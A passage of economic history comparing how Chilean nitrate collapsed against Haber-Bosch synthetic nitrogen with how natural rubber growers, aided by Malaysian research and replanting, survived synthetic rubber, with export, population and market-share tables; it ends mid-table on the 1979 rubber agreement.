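Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but its atoms are tightly bound in pairs and rarely react with anything. In 1909 Fritz Haber, a German chemist, got nitrogen to combine with hydrogen in useful amounts on a laboratory bench. Carl Bosch, an engineer at BASF, the firm that had launched synthetic indigo, had the method working in a factory by 1913. The Haber-Bosch process has four main steps:

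1. The factory takes nitrogen from air and hydrogen from another source. The early plants got their hydrogen by passing steam over hot coke.
2. Compressors raise the mixture to roughly 200 times atmospheric pressure. The plant heats it to 400–500 °C and passes it over an iron catalyst, where some of it turns into ammonia: N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.
3. Cooling turns the ammonia into a liquid, which the plant draws off. Pumps send the remaining gas round again.
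4. The factory turns the ammonia into a fertiliser such as ammonium sulphate, or burns it over platinum to make nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. Wilhelm Ostwald, another German chemist, had developed this last method.

Synthetic indigo took 19 years to get from the laboratory to the market. Haber's ammonia took four.

Nitric acid made from ammonia is identical to nitric acid made from Chilean nitrate, and a factory can add soda to it to make sodium nitrate, the compound Chile exported. Rodríguez-Morales therefore calls the German product a perfect substitute. Most farmers cared mainly about the price per kilo of nitrogen, whichever compound it came in. Chilean nitrate was at a disadvantage because it is only about 16 percent nitrogen, and buyers also paid to ship the rest.

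Fear of scarcity helped draw chemists to the problem. Chile's deposits were not nearly exhausted at the time, although *Fritz Haber* (2011) describes them that way. Chile exported more nitrate in 1929 than in 1913 and was still mining it in the 1960s.

### The war and the German market

Germany bought 38 percent of Chile's nitrate exports in 1912 and none from 1915 to 1918, because the British blockade cut it off. The outbreak of war caused panic in the nitrate desert. González Miranda (2006), in *Cruzando los Mallkus*, a history of Bolivian migrants in the nitrate works, reports that 118 of the 170 active works closed in 1914. About 48,000 workers and their families left between August and the middle of September. But the Allies soon needed nitrate for explosives, and exports reached a record of almost 3 million tonnes in 1916. By 1918 the United States was taking 57 percent of Chile's nitrate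 exports.

The blockade did more lasting harm to Chile through its effect on German industry. An entrepreneur of the kind Spriggs describes might have waited for a higher nitrate price, but Germany needed nitric acid for shells at almost any cost, and it came out of the war with large ammonia plants. In 1915 a writer in the trade journal *Chemische Industrie* argued that Germany had bought nearly a third of Chile's nitrate, so without German buyers the price would fall and chemical firms in other countries would get nitrate much more cheaply than German ones. After the war Germany kept its market closed to Chilean nitrate and relied on its own factories. González Miranda writes that Chileans resented this as disloyalty.

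### When the trade collapsed

Historians disagree by more than a decade about when nitrate's decline became irreversible. Album Desierto's export figures show why.

| Year | Nitrate exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1913 | 2.74 |
| 1916 | 2.99 |
| 1918 | 2.92 |
| 1919 | 0.92 |
| 1920 | 2.80 |
| 1921 | 1.11 |
| 1922 | 1.31 |
| 1925 | 2.52 |
| 1926 | 1.61 |
| 1929 | 2.90 |

González Miranda argues that the decline began with the First World War and that the final crisis began in 1920, ten years before the usual date. Exports had fallen by more than two-thirds when the war ended, and after a brief recovery they fell by 60 percent in 1921. The price in Liverpool dropped from £24–25 a ton in 1920 to £13–14 the next year. From about this time, shelters and soup kitchens for the unemployed became common in the north. In one telegram, the governor of Tarapacá reported 4,407 people in the four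 shelters and at the soup kitchen of Iquique, the province's main port.

Rodríguez-Morales dates the collapse of Chile's nitrate industry to 1931. By her account, prices fell by more than 90 percent, over 200 nitrate works closed and exports practically ceased. She also tests an earlier date, 1928, when German synthetic nitrate went on sale in world markets, and describes that launch as unexpected. It is unlikely to have surprised anyone who followed the nitrogen trade, because factories were already supplying almost three times as much nitrogen as Chile in 1925–26, according to League of Nations figures that González Miranda reproduces.

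| Nitrogen consumed (thousand tonnes) | From Chilean nitrate | Manufactured | Chilean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–26 | 324 | 934 | 26% |
| 1929–30 | 364 | 1,587 | 19% |
| 1930–31 | 244 | 1,377 | 15% |
| 1931–32 | 138 | 1,417 | 9% |
| 1932–33 | 127 | 1,620 | 7% |

"Manufactured" nitrogen probably includes ammonia recovered from coke ovens and gasworks, an older source, so Haber-Bosch plants did not make all of it. The table also shows that customers still used some Chilean nitrate after 1931.

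The rival dates conflict less if one separates market share from output. Chile produced just over half of the world's nitrogen in 1913 but only a quarter of it by 1925–26. Its share therefore fell below half within about 12 years of the launch of Haber-Bosch, and perhaps much sooner, since it was only just above half in 1913. Exports held up until 1929 because the world was using far more nitrogen. An owner following the market could reasonably have given up hope in the early 1920s, while a labourer at one of the larger works might have seen no sign of lasting decline until 1930.

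### The slump and the synthetic

The Great Depression began late in 1929, just as the new ammonia plants were flooding the market with synthetic nitrogen. Sicotte (2024) notes in *Fertilizer for Victory*, a study of the wartime nitrate trade, that nobody has tried to estimate statistically how much the Depression and synthetic nitrogen each contributed to the fall in demand for Chilean nitrate.

A rough calculation from the League's figures suggests that the shrinking world market explains about a sixth of the fall in Chile's nitrogen sales between 1929–30 and 1932–33, and Chile's falling share of that market explains the rest. World consumption of nitrogen fell by 10 percent over the period. If Chile had kept its 19 percent share, its sales would have fallen by 38,000 tonnes of nitrogen, but they fell by 237,000.

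That suggests synthetic fertiliser was the main cause, but the slump may also have reduced Chile's share. Owners of ammonia plants had already paid to build them, so they would keep selling even at very low prices. Governments short of foreign currency had a reason to favour domestic fertiliser.

Nitrogen was already oversupplied, however, before the worst of the Depression. In 1929–30 the world produced about 250,000 tonnes more than it used. In the first months of 1930, 17 works in Tarapacá, more than half the province's total, stopped production. An official list attributes 14 of the stoppages to overproduction, two to tight credit and one to high costs. Chile would probably have lost most of this trade even without the Depression, though more slowly.

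### Cartels and the export tax

The producers' oldest response to a weak market was to restrict output. They formed five cartels between 1880 and 1914, all legal and public. Carrera Galleguillos used monthly records of each plant to work out what these agreements cost. High cartel prices attracted about four extra plants a year, or 5 percent of the initial number, and plants that entered under a cartel were less productive than those that entered under competition. Existing members would have earned 40 percent more if they could have kept newcomers out. Early methods of allocating quotas also raised production costs, one by about 10 percent and its successor by about 20 percent.

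Chile's nitrate industry had more high-cost plants than it needed when synthetic nitrogen arrived. But Carrera Galleguillos calculates that average productivity would have been only 3 percent higher if producers had competed instead of forming the last two cartels. That difference is too small to explain why Chile could not match the ammonia plants.

González Miranda argues more broadly that the producers should have cut their costs instead of restricting output to keep the price up. High prices did give buyers a reason to look for other sources of nitrogen, though the blockade gave Germany a much stronger one. The quotas also led to layoffs. *Minería, crisis económicas y flujos migratorios en Atacama meridional* (Godoy Orellana, 2019), a study of the southern nitrate district of Taltal, describes how works that had filled their quota stopped production and dismissed their labourers, then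 hired again when they needed to produce more.

The export tax also kept Chilean nitrate expensive, and González Miranda counts the state's reluctance to lower it among the main mistakes of the period. In 1928 A. T. Vernazza, a Chilean writer on the nitrate problem, proposed that companies should pay less tax the more they exported. González Miranda thinks the idea came too late. It could also have reduced state revenue. If Time's figure of $30 million in tax revenue refers to 1929, the tax came to about $10 a tonne. Halving it would have cost the state $15 million if exports had stayed the same. Exports would have had to double to make up the loss, and they would not have doubled in a glutted market.

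### The Guggenheim process and COSACH

*Rich beyond the Dreams of Avarice* (O'Brien, 2011) traces how the Guggenheims, an American mining family, used new techniques and good relations with governments, first in Mexican silver, then in Chilean copper and finally in Chilean nitrate. They tried to make nitrate cheaper with a new process. Most existing plants used the Shanks process, which needed fairly rich ore and a lot of fuel to boil it. The Guggenheim process used machines to handle poorer ore and dissolved the nitrate at a lower temperature.

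González Miranda considers it the most successful of the new methods, though not enough to save the old industry. It kept Chilean nitrate on sale, but production came from two large plants in the province of Antofagasta, María Elena and Pedro de Valdivia, which used a fraction of the labour. As a result, many of the older works and the camps around them no longer had a purpose.

In 1931 most of the producers merged into a single company, COSACH, in which the state took half the shares in place of its export tax. González Miranda and Lizama Gavilán (2021), in *COSACH and the Crisis of the Saltpetre Industry*, present the merger as an attempt to reorganise the industry so that it could survive as the mainstay of the economy. COSACH had heavy debts and large unsold stocks, faced the worst market in the industry's history, and lasted less than two years. The state had made a poor exchange, because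 it gave up a tax owed on every tonne exported in return for dividends that a struggling company could not pay.

### COVENSA and the American purchases

The government dissolved COSACH in 1933 and the following year created COVENSA, the Chilean Nitrate and Iodine Sales Corporation. Private firms went on making nitrate, but only COVENSA could export it, and it set each producer's quota. After servicing part of COSACH's debt and taking out the government's share, it passed the remaining profit to the firms. The state and the producers each chose five of the ten directors, and in practice the finance minister was president.

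This arrangement lasted much longer than COSACH. By the outbreak of the Second World War, the industry had come out of bankruptcy and recovered, according to the conference paper *Fertilizer for Victory*. The recovery coincided with the end of the Depression, so it cannot all be attributed to COVENSA.

The Second World War cut Chile off from many of its customers, but the United States needed nitrogen for food and explosives. It imported 900,000 tons of Chilean nitrate in 1942, which by Sicotte's figures contained nitrogen equal to 35 percent of what American farms used that year. *Asking for the Impossible* puts the wartime total at about 3 million tons, at around $35 a ton, which comes to a little over $100 million. In the same years the American government spent more than $200 million on ten synthetic ammonia plants of its own.

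Chile spent much of the war asking the United States to limit the use of those plants in peacetime, and the United States offered to consult it. After the war the American government sold nearly all of them to private firms, which made fertiliser that competed directly with Chilean nitrate. The damage was smaller than Chile had feared, because the fighting had destroyed most of the ammonia plants in the Axis countries and farmers across Europe and Asia needed fertiliser to restore exhausted soils. World fertiliser use then grew for decades. Chile gained little from that growth because its costs were high, and its producers moved into specialty products, for which some buyers would still pay a premium.

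### Mining provinces and the commercial centre

The industry's fate is weak evidence of how the regions that depended on it fared. To study the regions, Rodríguez-Morales digitised 62 volumes of official statistics and built a yearly record of manufacturing in up to 24 provinces from 1909 to 1951. She looks at two northern provinces, Tarapacá and Antofagasta, where the nitrate was mined and refined, and two central ones, Santiago and Valparaíso, where the owners, managers, traders and banks were based. Head offices today are often similarly far from the call centres that serve them.

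Her main method is called synthetic control, which has nothing to do with synthetic nitrate. The problem is that nobody can observe what northern Chile would have been like if nitrate had not collapsed. The researcher therefore builds a stand-in from other provinces. An algorithm gives each one a weight, say 50 percent for one province, 30 for another and 20 for a third, so that their weighted average follows the real north as closely as possible before the collapse. The effect in each later year is

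actual value − weighted average of the comparison provinces.

For example, if an index of northern industry stood at 80 in 1935 and the stand-in at 100, the estimated effect would be −20. Rodríguez-Morales averages these gaps over the years up to 1951. She also uses a variant, synthetic difference-in-differences, which allows for a constant gap before the collapse and counts only the change in that gap. To judge whether a result could be chance, she repeats the analysis on provinces that had no nitrate trade and checks how large the false effects are. She compares both pairs of provinces with the same 20 others.

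These are her estimates with the collapse dated to 1931. Those marked "n.s." are not significantly different from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Effect on | North, synthetic control | North, variant | Centre, synthetic control | Centre, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial scale | −0.19 (n.s.) | −0.14 (n.s.) | 1.94 | 0.99 |
| Industrial efficiency | −0.19 (n.s.) | −0.16 (n.s.) | 1.43 | 0.84 |
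| Concentration | 0.068 | 0.071 | −0.029 (n.s.) | −0.016 (n.s.) |

Dating the collapse to 1928 gives much the same pattern. In the centre, production, wages, the value of factories and the number of firms all rose strongly, mostly in existing branches such as chemicals, textiles and metalworking. Northern manufacturing stagnated or shrank a little. It also became more concentrated, as measured by the sum of the squares of each branch's share. Only food processing and papermaking grew in the north relative to the stand-in, and they were too small to employ many former nitrate workers.

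Rodríguez-Morales attributes the contrast to what each region owned. Santiago's money, business contacts and managerial skill could move from nitrate into textiles without leaving the city. In the north, a nitrate works had no other use and was worth little more than scrap once it closed, and most workers had done only manual labour. Some labour and capital appear to have moved into copper, where output rose and the work needed similar skills.

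The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Rodríguez-Morales standardised the scale index, so an estimate of 1.94 means 1.94 standard deviations and cannot be converted into a multiple. She nevertheless reads the scale estimates as logarithms, which would mean that industry in the centre grew to between 2.7 and 7.4 times what it would otherwise have been. Her separate estimates for production, wages and assets do use logarithms and also lie between about 1 and 2, so the index is not the only evidence for a large increase.

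Even so, the larger estimates are doubtful. Santiago and Valparaíso were Chile's main industrial provinces, and an average of smaller provinces is unlikely to match them. Ordinary synthetic control would count part of the gap that existed before the collapse as an effect of the collapse. The variant corrects for this and halves the estimated effect on scale.

The Depression poses a harder problem. When Chile's export earnings collapsed in 1931, imports became scarce, and domestic producers of cloth and chemicals gained customers. Provinces that already had factories could gain the most, with or without nitrate money. Rodríguez-Morales acknowledges that part of the centre's growth may have come from such import substitution. Her comparison provinces cannot remove this effect, because few of them had much industry to expand. The estimates for the centre therefore probably measure what it gained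 from the whole crisis. The loss of nitrate exports contributed to that crisis, since nitrate had earned so much of Chile's foreign currency, but nobody can say how much of the centre's gain came from capital that left the nitrate trade.

The lack of a significant effect in the north is only weak evidence that little happened there. With only two provinces to study, the margin of error is wide, and the first estimate in the table is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.78 standard deviations to a rise of 0.40. If González Miranda is right that the decline began around 1920, some of the damage had already happened during the years Rodríguez-Morales used to construct the stand-in. Her figures do show fairly clearly that no new industry grew up in the north to replace nitrate.

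### Whether the north emptied

*The Demographic Consequences of the End of Chile's Nitrate Boom, c.1907–1940* (Rivero-Cantillano et al., 2020) argues that nitrate production did not fall substantially and stayed high up to the 1960s. It finds that the nitrate population shrank only to a limited extent, in some areas and for a short time. The paper therefore rejects the traditional account, in which the crisis drove people out of the nitrate districts for good.

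Godoy Orellana replied to Rivero-Cantillano and his colleagues before their article was printed. He writes that companies in Taltal closed or dismantled 13 works after 1930 and ran only three or four others, with long interruptions. The desert around the port lost its people, and the local railway company sold its network, which the buyers gradually took apart. He also objects to the article's use of the *cantón* as a unit, because this was an informal name for a cluster of works and had no fixed boundary, whereas the census counted people by official district.

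The claim about production is too strong for the early 1930s. According to the League of Nations, Chile's output fell 85 percent, from 464,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1929–30 to 71,000 in 1932–33. The claim fits the following decades better, when the industry recovered part of its trade. In 1942 alone, the United States bought 900,000 tons of nitrate, equal to nearly a third of Chile's total exports in 1929.

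On population, the census figures that González Miranda gives for Tarapacá fall between the two accounts.

| Census | Population | Bolivians |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 82,126 | 15,652 |
| 1920 | 79,370 | 8,240 |
| 1930 | 83,530 | 4,643 |
| 1940 | 77,304 | 3,403 |
| 1952 | 69,024 | 2,355 |
| 1960 | 93,999 | 4,831 |

Tarapacá's population fell by only 7 percent in the 1930s, but it kept falling until at least 1952, while Chile's population as a whole grew. The 7 percent figure probably understates the loss, because Chile took the 1930 census in late November, and more than 10,000 people had already left the province by October. The population series may also not always cover the whole province, since its 1907 figure is almost 28,000 below the total that Album Desierto gives from the same census.

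Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different places. The industry shifted towards the Guggenheim plants, whose two operators held 58 percent of COVENSA's quotas in 1942. National output could therefore recover while Taltal and much of Tarapacá lost their works permanently. Many people who left closed camps also remained in the region's population because they moved to another works, a port or a copper mine in the north.

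Cristina Guzmán, the daughter of Bolivian migrants, described such a life to González Miranda. She was born at a nitrate works in 1914. When the Aura works closed, the company moved everyone to the Irene works. Irene closed in 1926 and the workers went to Agua Santa, which closed in 1930. Her family then waited out part of the crisis in the town of Huara, until a nearby works took on many of the unemployed in 1931. A ten-yearly census would have recorded her as living in Tarapacá throughout.

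### Those who lost their work

People in the company camps had to leave when a works closed, because their housing came with the job. They usually received free passage. Between 6 September and 13 October 1930, nitrate companies paid for almost 7,000 men, women and children to sail from Tarapacá to Valparaíso. Shopkeepers and householders in the desert towns owned their property, which made it harder to leave. González Miranda writes that many of them stayed to wait for the works to reopen, some until they had nothing left.

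The state fed those who stayed, and in Tarapacá the number of full daily rations rose from 4,424 in mid-August 1931 to 13,128 three months later. The provincial governor explained that families had run through their savings and severance pay, and that work on a dam and on the port was stopping or nearly finished. Job losses had also spread beyond the mines to dockworkers, who had almost no nitrate to load, and then to bus drivers, bakers and nightwatchmen. Dismissed workers were arriving even from María Elena and Pedro de Valdivia, the plants with the lowest costs. Officials tried to send the unemployed to wash for gold, settle the far south or work in farming districts, but the whole country was in a slump and other provinces had little work to offer.

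Less is known about those who kept their jobs. Sicotte lists Mauricio Casanova's 2022 article on nitrate workers' real wages after the crisis among recent research that stresses how durable the industry was. Wages at the surviving works help in judging the industry, but they exclude the workers who lost their jobs at the works that closed.

Many of the dismissed workers were Bolivians, and when they went home, part of the unemployment left Chile with them. In April 1931 the Chilean government agreed to pay for 300 unemployed Bolivians to travel to the border, and officials in the nitrate districts listed others who wanted to go. The administrator on site at a planned reservoir advised against continuing the project after finding that the work suited mainly Bolivian labourers, who could stand the altitude. Many families walked home across the Andes with their children on mules.

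New arrivals also fell. Galaz-Mandakovic and Garcés (2021), in *Jornaleros bolivianos en el Cantón Central (1879-1946)*, examined the files of 3,794 Bolivians who registered in Antofagasta. They found 1,541 entries in the 1920s and 416 in the 1930s, a fall of 73 percent. Of the day labourers in these files, 63 percent came from the department of Cochabamba, a farming region where many had combined farm work with spells in the mines. Those who returned could at least look for farm work, but their villages had lost the wages from Chile, and the Chilean provinces' figures don't include that loss.

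## Rubber: why natural growers survived a synthetic rival

Chilean nitrate lost its market to factories that sold the same nitrogen for less. Synthetic rubber, which the United States government had paid to develop, also took more than half of its market. Yet the world now uses about five times as much natural rubber as it did in 1970. Growing demand explains much of this. The rest is harder to divide between the chemistry of rubber and government help for growers.

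Natural rubber comes from latex, the milky fluid of the tree *Hevea brasiliensis*. Workers called tappers cut the bark and collect the latex in cups. By the Second World War, most of the world's rubber came from plantations and small farms in South-East Asia. The tree is native to the Amazon, where an earlier rubber trade had collapsed for a reason other than competition from synthetic rubber.

### The Amazon's earlier collapse

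In the late nineteenth century Brazil sold almost 90 percent of the world's traded rubber, according to the economic historians Frank and Musacchio. Amazon tappers walked between wild trees and could work for only about half the year because of the rains. Labour was scarce, and employers had to ship in most of the food. In 1876 the Englishman Henry Wickham smuggled 70,000 seeds to London, and British and Dutch colonies in Asia later grew the trees in plantations. Around 1910 an Asian plantation needed about £210 of investment per tapper, against £337 in Brazil, and its tappers were potentially 80 percent more productive. Demand for car tyres drove up the price of rubber, investors planted on a huge scale, and by about 1913 plantation exports had overtaken Brazil's.

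Brazil could not easily copy the plantations. Henry Ford's company began planting rubber in the Amazon in 1928 and lost its trees to a leaf blight (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). The same disease troubled a second site, and in 1945 the company sold both at a loss of about $20 million.

The Amazon therefore lost its rubber trade to other growers, with no synthetic involved. Its collapse is evidence of what happens when production moves to a cheaper place, but not of how a crop fares against a factory product. The Amazon did resemble Chile in one respect. *Institutions, Geography and Market Power* (Fernandes 2009) finds that the region had considerable market power before 1910 and that taxing rubber exports raised its welfare.

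### The American wartime programme

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from 97 percent of its natural rubber. American factories had used 781,000 long tons the year before (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne), and the national stockpile peaked at 634,000 in April 1942. The Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed that summer, recommended nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, mainly to save tyres.

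Officials had foreseen the danger. Standard Oil of New Jersey had a plan for a synthetic rubber industry ready by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled it in February 1941 as a waste of public money. He also bought natural rubber slowly, hoping the price would fall. In September 1940 he had told Roosevelt that the growers were "not enthusiastic about our building synthetic plants". By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a plant for the most difficult ingredient.

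That ingredient was butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use at the time. The plants combined three parts butadiene with one part styrene, a liquid that chemical firms already made. The two linked into long chains to form a rubber that the Americans called GR-S, for "government rubber-styrene". Germany already made the same type under the name Buna S.

The government eventually built 51 plants at a cost of about $700 million. The polymer science website pslc.ws gives the yearly output of GR-S:

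| Year | GR-S produced (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

*Synthetic Rubber* (1958), a study by the economist Robert Solo for the US Senate, judges the wartime synthetic rubber program more harshly than the many accounts that treat it as a triumph of planning. The Survey Committee had called for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all types in 1943, the year it considered critical, but the plants made only 217,235 tons, or 36 percent. Solo blamed the decision to make so much of the butadiene from petroleum, because the processes were largely untried and competed with aviation fuel for materials and equipment. Plants that made butadiene from alcohol, a simpler method, supplied more than four-fifths of it in 1943.

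Field agrees that alcohol would have been faster and cheaper in wartime. But petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run, and Standard Oil wanted an industry that could survive after the war. Choosing petroleum therefore slowed the war programme but gave growers a stronger competitor in peacetime.

That competitor could have been smaller. Field calculates that the United States could have bought and stored enough natural rubber before the war to replace all the synthetic rubber made during it, at a cost of about $780 million. The synthetic programme cost about $2.16 billion to build and run. This comparison overstates the programme's cost a little, because the plants still had some value after the war, but the gap is wide. With a bigger stockpile, American firms might still have developed synthetic rubber, but probably later and on a smaller scale. As with nitrogen, a government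 paid to scale up the substitute because a war cut off the natural good.

### From war plants to private competitors

After the war the government still owned the plants and paid private companies a fixed fee to run them. Solo pointed out that an operator earned the same fee whether or not it improved the process. In 1950 President Truman sent Congress a plan to sell the plants, but the Korean War delayed it. Congress authorised the sale in 1953, and in January 1955 a three-man commission recommended buyers for plants that could make 689,600 tons of GR-S a year. Time reported that the government's 27 plants had cost $500 million and then had a book value of $160 million.

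Few companies competed to buy the plants. Each plant that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber, except the one in Los Angeles, drew a single bid, from the tyre or rubber company that had been running it. Oil companies bid only for the butadiene plants beside their own refineries. Solo thought that the operators' experience, their patents and perhaps some collusion had kept other bidders away.

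Who bought the synthetic rubber plants mattered more to growers in Asia than how much the buyers paid. Tyre companies, the largest customers for natural rubber, now owned factories that made its substitute. Oil companies also bought plants, and they had by-products to sell. A government might have closed the plants once natural rubber was plentiful again, but private owners had good reason to keep them running as long as the price of synthetic rubber covered their running costs. They could also now profit from improving the product.

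### Market share and tonnage

The United States alone made about three-quarters of a million tons of GR-S in 1945, when most Asian growers were just emerging from the Japanese occupation, so synthetic rubber must have supplied most of the world's new rubber that year. Natural rubber regained the lead as shipments from Asia resumed, but from 1948 the synthetic share rose steadily, passing half by about 1960 and 60 percent by 1969.

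German chemists first made Buna S in 1929, and their firm was producing it on a large scale by about 1937. Natural rubber then took a little over 20 years to fall below half of the peacetime market, longer than natural indigo or nitrate took.

Growers produced roughly 2 million tonnes of natural rubber in 1960 and 3 million in 1970. The table's totals for those years are based on UNIDO's shares.

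| | Natural rubber (million tonnes) | Natural share | Total market (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.0 | 45% | 4.4 |
| 1970 | 3.0 | 33% | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 15.5 | 49% | 31.9 |

In the 1960s natural rubber's share of the market shrank by about a quarter, but the market doubled, so growers sold about 50% more. If the market had stayed at 4.4 million tonnes, growers with a one-third share would have sold only 1.5 million.

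The 2025 figures come from the International Rubber Study Group (IRSG), an organisation of governments that compiles the industry's statistics. European Rubber Journal's *IRSG expects significant growth in rubber demand to 2032* gives the group's forecast of 15.73 million tonnes of natural rubber and 16.77 million of synthetic. Macplas' *A market in pause* reports that the actual total was 31.9 million tonnes. Natural rubber use grew by 0.4 percent instead of the expected 2 percent, which implies that it reached about 15.5 million tonnes.

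Natural rubber has regained much of the share it lost. If its share had stayed at the 1970 level, growers would have sold about 10.6 million tonnes in 2025, nearly 5 million less than they did. Fisher and Pry's formula cannot produce such a reversal.

### Heavy tyres and the price of oil

Tyres used 18 million tonnes of rubber in 2024, according to JATMA's *Consumption of Rubber by Tyre and Tyre Products*, which is more than half of all rubber, natural and synthetic. A tyre flattens slightly where it meets the road and springs back as it turns, which converts some of the energy to heat. GR-S heats up more than natural rubber. A thin car tyre can shed the heat, but a thick truck tyre under a heavy load may get hot enough to fail. Aircraft tyres must withstand an even more sudden load on landing. Natural rubber also resists tearing well, because its very regular molecules line up and form crystals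 when stretched, which stiffens the rubber around a cut.

Wartime planners underestimated this problem. In 1942 the government's rubber agency told the Survey Committee that manufacturers needed to blend in at most 10 percent natural rubber. By the end of the war natural rubber made up about 30 percent of requirements, and large truck and aircraft tyres had to be made without any synthetic rubber. In 1944 unused synthetic rubber piled up while stocks of natural rubber fell to 93,650 long tons. The US Senate study found that even after the war manufacturers were reluctant to use less than 40 percent natural rubber.

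Radial tyres, which spread from Europe to most of the world's cars in the 1960s and 1970s, gave growers another advantage. Their thin sidewalls bend a lot, and their layers must stick together and hold their shape before the factory cures them with heat. Uncured natural rubber is stickier and stronger than uncured GR-S. Car tyres, where synthetic rubber had done best, therefore began to need more natural rubber.

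By 1959 chemists could make synthetic rubber with mechanical properties equal to those of natural rubber. One type, polyisoprene, has almost the same molecule as natural rubber, but Dunham noted about a decade later that firms still made only fairly small quantities of it. He expected it and polybutadiene, another new type, to become the main threat to natural rubber in heavy tyres. The threat was smaller than he feared, largely because the raw material for polyisoprene cost more than butadiene. In terms of the price ceiling, growers faced one substitute with a low cost *c* but a large quality premium *q* in heavy tyres, and another with almost no *q* but a high *c*. They needed both the large *q* on the first and the high *c* of the second. A cheap way to make polyisoprene could have left them in the position of the Chilean nitrate companies.

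The cost of synthetic rubber also depends on the price of oil. Suppose that a kilo costs $1.50 to make, including $0.60 for materials from petroleum, and that tyre makers will pay $0.20 more for natural rubber. The ceiling on natural rubber's price is then $1.70. If the petroleum materials double in price, the ceiling rises to $2.30, and growers may get 35 percent more per kilo without doing anything differently. The oil shocks of the 1970s helped growers in this way when natural rubber's market share was near its lowest.

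The same thing happened in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East disrupted oil shipments. Brent crude averaged more than $101 a barrel in March, and the trade magazine Tyre Trends wrote that tyre makers had a strong incentive to favour natural rubber. By September a shortage of butadiene was forcing buyers to switch to it, according to *天然橡胶价格创近两年新高 轮胎企业密集发布涨价通知* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

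Oil was only one cause of the rise in natural rubber prices. The Chinese newspaper 经济观察报, in *三大原料暴涨逼退利润，60余家轮胎厂集体提价* (2026), reported that synthetic rubber prices had generally risen by 15 to 20 percent, while natural rubber was up 28 percent for the year by 9 October. The larger rise in natural rubber suggests that the cost of synthetic rubber was not the only factor, and the newspaper also cited ageing trees, heavy rain and speculation. High oil prices can also hurt growers by weakening demand. Rubber World's *Global rubber consumption falls 5.3 percent in Q1* shows that total use fell in the first quarter of 2026, most sharply in the Americas.

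### Malaysia's response

Malaya, which became part of Malaysia in 1963, was the largest producer of natural rubber after the war, and many of its trees were old. Its government could not change the price of synthetic rubber, so it tried to lower the cost of natural rubber.

It paid for this mainly with a levy on rubber exports. Part of the money went to the Rubber Research Institute, founded in the 1920s. Foreign buyers had a substitute, so growers could not pass much of the levy on to them and were in effect paying for their own research. The planters of Bihar had also financed research, but their trade shrank too fast to support it, whereas rubber exports funded research for decades.

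The institute's most valuable product was better trees. Its scientists selected trees with unusually high latex yields and grafted their buds onto young rootstock, so that each new tree was a copy of a good one. They also worked on fertilisers, gentler ways of cutting the bark, and chemicals that kept the latex flowing longer. Yields rose from 400–500 kilos a hectare after the war to 1,800–3,000 by 1973.

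The second range can only describe good plantings of the new trees. In the mid-1970s Malaysia produced roughly 1.5 million tonnes of rubber from about 2 million hectares, an average of about 750 kilos per hectare, though some of the trees were still too young to tap. Much of the country had not yet benefited from the research.

Replanting was the obstacle because it meant six years without rubber from the replanted land. A family with two hectares, each yielding 450 kilos a year, would lose 5,400 kilos over that time. If the new trees then yielded 1,500 kilos a hectare, the family would gain 2,100 kilos a year and make up the lost output in less than three years of tapping. The investment was excellent, but the family first had to get through six years without rubber income. From 1952, a replanting fund, also financed by a levy, gave smallholders grants to help them do so. Malaysia no longer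 dominates the rubber industry, but it still offers the grants, and in 2026 the government raised them to 20,000 ringgit a hectare.

Malaysia also changed how it sold rubber. Buyers had traditionally judged smoked sheets by eye, while makers of synthetic rubber could guarantee the properties of every bale. In 1965 Malaysia introduced a scheme that graded rubber by laboratory tests, including one for dirt, and sold it in compact wrapped blocks. This removed part of synthetic rubber's advantage in uniformity, an advantage that had greatly helped synthetic indigo compete with natural indigo cakes.

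Finally, Malaysia shifted away from rubber. Estates replaced old rubber trees with oil palms, which suit the same climate and start producing sooner. The Federal Land Development Authority, founded in 1956, cleared forest and settled poor families there to grow mostly rubber at first and increasingly oil palm later. In 1976 rubber still earned a quarter of Malaysia's export income, but by then the country also had a second large crop and a growing manufacturing sector.

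### Estates, smallholders and tappers

Estate companies were in the best position to gain. They had the money to replant early, enough land to do it in stages, and managers who could apply the institute's advice. When palm oil offered a better return, they could switch, and their owners kept the land and its value.

Smallholders who replanted also did well, since they owned the better trees and kept the income from them. But the grants did less for families with the smallest plots, who could least afford to stop tapping. These families paid the levy on every kilo they sold, and those that never replanted got little in return. To that extent, the levy moved money from the poorest growers to those with more land.

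Productivity research protected landowners more reliably than hired tappers, who owned no trees and received no grants. A tapper can cut only so many trees in a morning, so a better tree mainly raises the amount of rubber each tapper collects. If yields quadruple and output doubles, the estate needs half as many tappers. Those who stay may earn more, particularly if their pay depends on weight or they have a strong union, but the others must find new work. The switch to oil palm cut more jobs, because a hectare of palms needs fewer workers than a hectare of rubber. Many estate tappers were Indian labourers or their descendants and lived in company housing, so they could lose their homes along with their jobs, as Chilean nitrate workers did when their camps closed.

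New settlement schemes and factories did offer some of these workers a way out. Malaysia's economy grew quickly from the 1970s, and a tapper's child had a much better chance of finding a factory job than the child of a nitrate worker in Tarapacá in 1931. That growth probably helped the workers who left rubber more than any rubber policy did.

### Price agreements

Producers had tried to keep prices up long before synthetic rubber was a serious competitor. After the price collapsed in 1921, Britain restricted exports from its Asian colonies under the Stevenson plan, using coupons that limited how much each plantation could export. The price began to rise in 1924, but Dutch colonies had stayed outside the scheme and sold more. Prices then fell in 1926, according to Frank and Musacchio, and Britain abandoned the plan in 1928. A second cartel followed in the 1930s. These schemes made American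 buyers eager to find other sources of rubber, and Ford's plantations in Brazil were one result.

The International Natural Rubber Agreement of 1979 was more modest. Importing countries joined as well as exporters, and the two sides shared the cost of a buffer stock of up to 550,000 tonnes. The agreement set a reference price of 210 Malaysian-Singapore cents a kilo, with a band around it:

| Market price (cents per kilo) | What the stock's manager did |
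|---|---|
| Above 252 | had to sell rubber |
| 242 to 252 | could sell |
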